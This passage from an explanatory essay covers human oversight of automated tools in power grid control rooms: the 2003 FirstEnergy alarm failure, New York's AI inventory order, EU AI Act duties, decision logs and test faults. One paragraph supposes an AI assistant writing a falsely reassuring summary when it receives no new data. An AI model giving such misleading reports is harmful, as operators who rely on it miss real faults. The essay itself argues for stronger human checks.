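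The computers automatically paged FirstEnergy's support staff, who restarted them at about 15:08. The staff thought they had solved the problem and did not check with the operators that the alarms were working. The operators had not noticed the alarm failure, so they could not report it. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the failure to a flaw in software with four million lines of code.

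The regional reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent Transmission System Operator (MISO), should have provided an independent check, but its state estimator produced a bad solution at about 12:15 because the model did not include a line outage. An analyst turned off the program's automatic five-minute runs to correct the data, then forgot to turn them back on before going to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because the model was missing another outage, and it did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

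At 14:32, the neighbouring company American Electric Power called FirstEnergy about a line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm or record of it. Staff at MISO and a nuclear plant also called as conditions worsened. A few days after the blackout, Shepard (2003) reported in *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* that MISO and FirstEnergy had spoken at least three times. The Task Force found that the operators used their outdated information to discount what other people told them. An operator did not tell support staff until about 15:42 that callers were reporting failed lines while nothing on the screens was updating.

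The operators had more than an hour to act after the alarms stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. The operators had the authority to do this but did not know they needed to. The Task Force also recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they shed load under approved rules, so it evidently did not assume they would be willing to do so.

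The investigators faulted FirstEnergy's training, communications and tree trimming as well as its software. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations. NERC is right about responsibility, but the failed alarm program still explains why trained operators waited so long to act. With working alarms, they would probably have learnt of the first tree contact at 15:05, an hour before the cascade.

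### Why silence looked normal

An empty alarm list can mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm program has stopped. FirstEnergy's operators had no display that showed which was true, and on almost every earlier afternoon without alarms, nothing had been wrong.

In principle, an operator can tell from a long silence that an alarm program may have failed. Suppose a control room normally gets six alarms an hour at random, and at the start of a given hour the alarm program has a one in 10,000 chance of having already failed. A working program would be silent for about one hour in 400, so after an hour of silence the chance that the program has failed is about 4 percent. After two hours of silence it is 94 percent. Real alarms come in bursts, so silence is weaker evidence than this. People also find it hard to notice that something is missing, especially if they are busy.

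The telephone calls were stronger evidence, but operators may have judged each one separately. A single caller can have a faulty meter or be looking at a problem in another company's area. If there were a one in 10 chance of such a call on an afternoon when the operators' screens were right, three calls with unrelated causes would happen on only one such afternoon in 1,000. An operator who explains away each call before considering the next would miss how unlikely they are together. It would have helped to have a simple rule that when two outside organisations report something the screens do not show, operators assume the screens are wrong until someone has checked them.

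AI assistants could make this problem worse if operators read a short summary instead of the raw alarms. A language model that receives no new data may still write a fluent report that nothing significant has happened. The report would be accurate about the data the model received, but it would sound more reassuring than an empty list.

### New York's inventory of AI uses

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for managing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative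 AI. The first filings were due within 60 days, by about 16 November.

The commission wrote that the extent of AI in New York's utilities "remains unclear", so an inventory is a sensible start. The commission's definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which could include a FLISR program with fixed rules. Including such programs would be useful, because operators can become complacent about any reliable tool, whether or not it learns from data.

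National Grid told reporters that it was reviewing the inquiry, would provide the inventory, and already had policies on customer data. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. Neither utility reported how often its staff correct its AI systems.

The order requires utilities to describe their checks, but a description does not show whether the checks work. A company could truthfully report that an operator approves every plan, even if that operator has not rejected one in three years. The commission could learn more by asking utilities to report in each later filing how many recommendations the tool made, how many of those staff rejected, and how many errors staff discovered only after acting on a recommendation.

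### European law and nuclear licensing

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of electricity, gas, water and heating. An AI system that protects equipment or people from a dangerous overload would probably count. An ordinary demand forecast probably would not, even though a bad forecast can cause trouble.

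Under the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject the system's output, and intervene or stop it. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

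These duties cover most of the assumptions behind human checking. Training supports skill, and the power to stop the system gives operators authority. But the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that a person must catch, and it is much easier to teach awareness of automation bias in a course than to demonstrate it during a night shift. The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so utilities need to confirm which date applies.

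Nuclear regulators test people more extensively, though they do not yet specifically test how people check AI. Under long-standing US rules, only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may operate a power reactor's controls. Licensed operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licence active, pass an operating test every year, and take a written examination at least every two years. Examiners' simulator scenarios include failed instruments as well as failed equipment, so operators must show that they can doubt a display's readings.

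In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI, which advise developers to consider how much autonomy a system has, how serious its failure would be, and how people will work with it. The principles are guidance and do not approve any particular tool. If a plant introduces an AI adviser, examiners could extend the existing tests by having the adviser recommend a plausible but wrong step. The results would also provide the evidence missing from the dispute over degree of automation.

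### Reconstructing what a tool did

A regulator or investigator can judge an operator's check only if there is a record of what the operator and the tool saw. Such records may be rare. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reports one expert's opinion that most utilities could not work out afterwards which information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use of AI.

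The gap matters more as companies let AI carry out whole processes. Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, plans to use some AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", Utility Dive reports. Its chief financial officer said that accountability would remain with human operators, but the company declined to say which processes it would automate. People who are assigned accountability for an agent can exercise it only if they can find out what the agent did.

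### Keeping people able to check

Manual practice is the most direct remedy for lost skills. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impossible, practise on a simulator. Some evidence suggests that manual practice also helps people notice errors. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants monitor automation in a flight simulation. Participants who took over the automated task for 10 minutes midway through the session later detected more automation failures than those for whom it stayed automated throughout.

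When operators practise on the live grid, some customers wait longer for power. In the earlier example of a fault, FLISR restored power to 600 customers in one minute, while an operator with remote switches took 10. Each such fault that an operator handles by hand would therefore add 5,400 customer-minutes of outage. A utility that has 100 such faults a year and uses 10 for practice would add 54,000 customer-minutes a year. The bad plan described earlier cut off another 2,000 customers for 90 minutes, or 180,000 customer-minutes, so the practice would make up for the added outage time if it prevented one such plan about every three years. Practising on recordings of past faults doesn't lengthen any outages, and operators can write their own plan before they see the tool's.

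Simulators include only faults that someone has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended training operators in general strategies instead of fixed responses. Instructors can still surprise a crew with a known fault. For grid operators, this could be a state estimator that stops updating or an assistant that reports on the wrong hour.

Test faults give operators practice in catching the tool's errors and let a company measure how many they catch. Airport screening already uses a similar method, with software inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A control room could occasionally show an operator a bad plan in acknowledgement mode, with execution blocked, and reveal afterwards that it was a test. If one real plan in 500 is bad and the utility adds one test for every 50 plans, operators would see about 11 bad plans in 500 instead of one.

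Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling operators that some errors are deliberate tests, and leaving those tests out of the tool's error record, should reduce this problem. An operator could still dismiss a real error as a test, so staff should have to respond to both in the same way. Testing should pause during storms and other emergencies.

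The evidence for showing operators a tool's errors comes mainly from training studies. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 24 participants an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency. A utility that runs its own tests would have to continue them for a long time to get a useful figure. If operators catch 24 of 30 test faults, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 61 to 92 percent.

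Extra checks can also overburden operators. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A company should therefore focus human checks on decisions where an error would be serious and a person has a good chance of finding it, and let software test the rest for overloads.

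Health signals show operators when the alarm system itself has failed, which FirstEnergy's operators could not see in 2003. Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" and wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously. A control room can send a harmless test event through the whole alarm chain every minute, with a separate timer that sounds if the event does not arrive. At FirstEnergy, this would have revealed that the alarm program had stopped by about 14:16, almost 50 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. The timer needs its own power supply and code, or the fault that stops the alarms might stop it too.

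Programs that people switch off for repairs also need a signal that shows whether they are running. If MISO's screens had shown the time of the estimator's last good solution in red once it was ten minutes old, someone would probably have noticed before 14:40 that the estimator was not running. An AI assistant should show the age of its data beside every summary and give no summary when the data are too old. But a health signal shows only that a tool is running, and a tool can run perfectly while giving bad advice. Little public evidence exists on how well current signals work. BTW Media points out that utilities still do not publish current data on the health of their alarm systems or the results of their drills.

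A decision log should record the data the tool read, its version, its advice, what the operator had on screen, and what the operator did and when. Engineers can then replay a bad decision, and managers can see whether operators are checking the advice at all. If running a simulation takes at least a minute and the log shows that operators approved 200 plans in about six seconds each, approval has become a formality. Managers should first find out whether the display already included a simulation, or whether the operators had too much else to do. If they use the log mainly to punish people, operators will learn to wait a minute before approving a plan without checking it.
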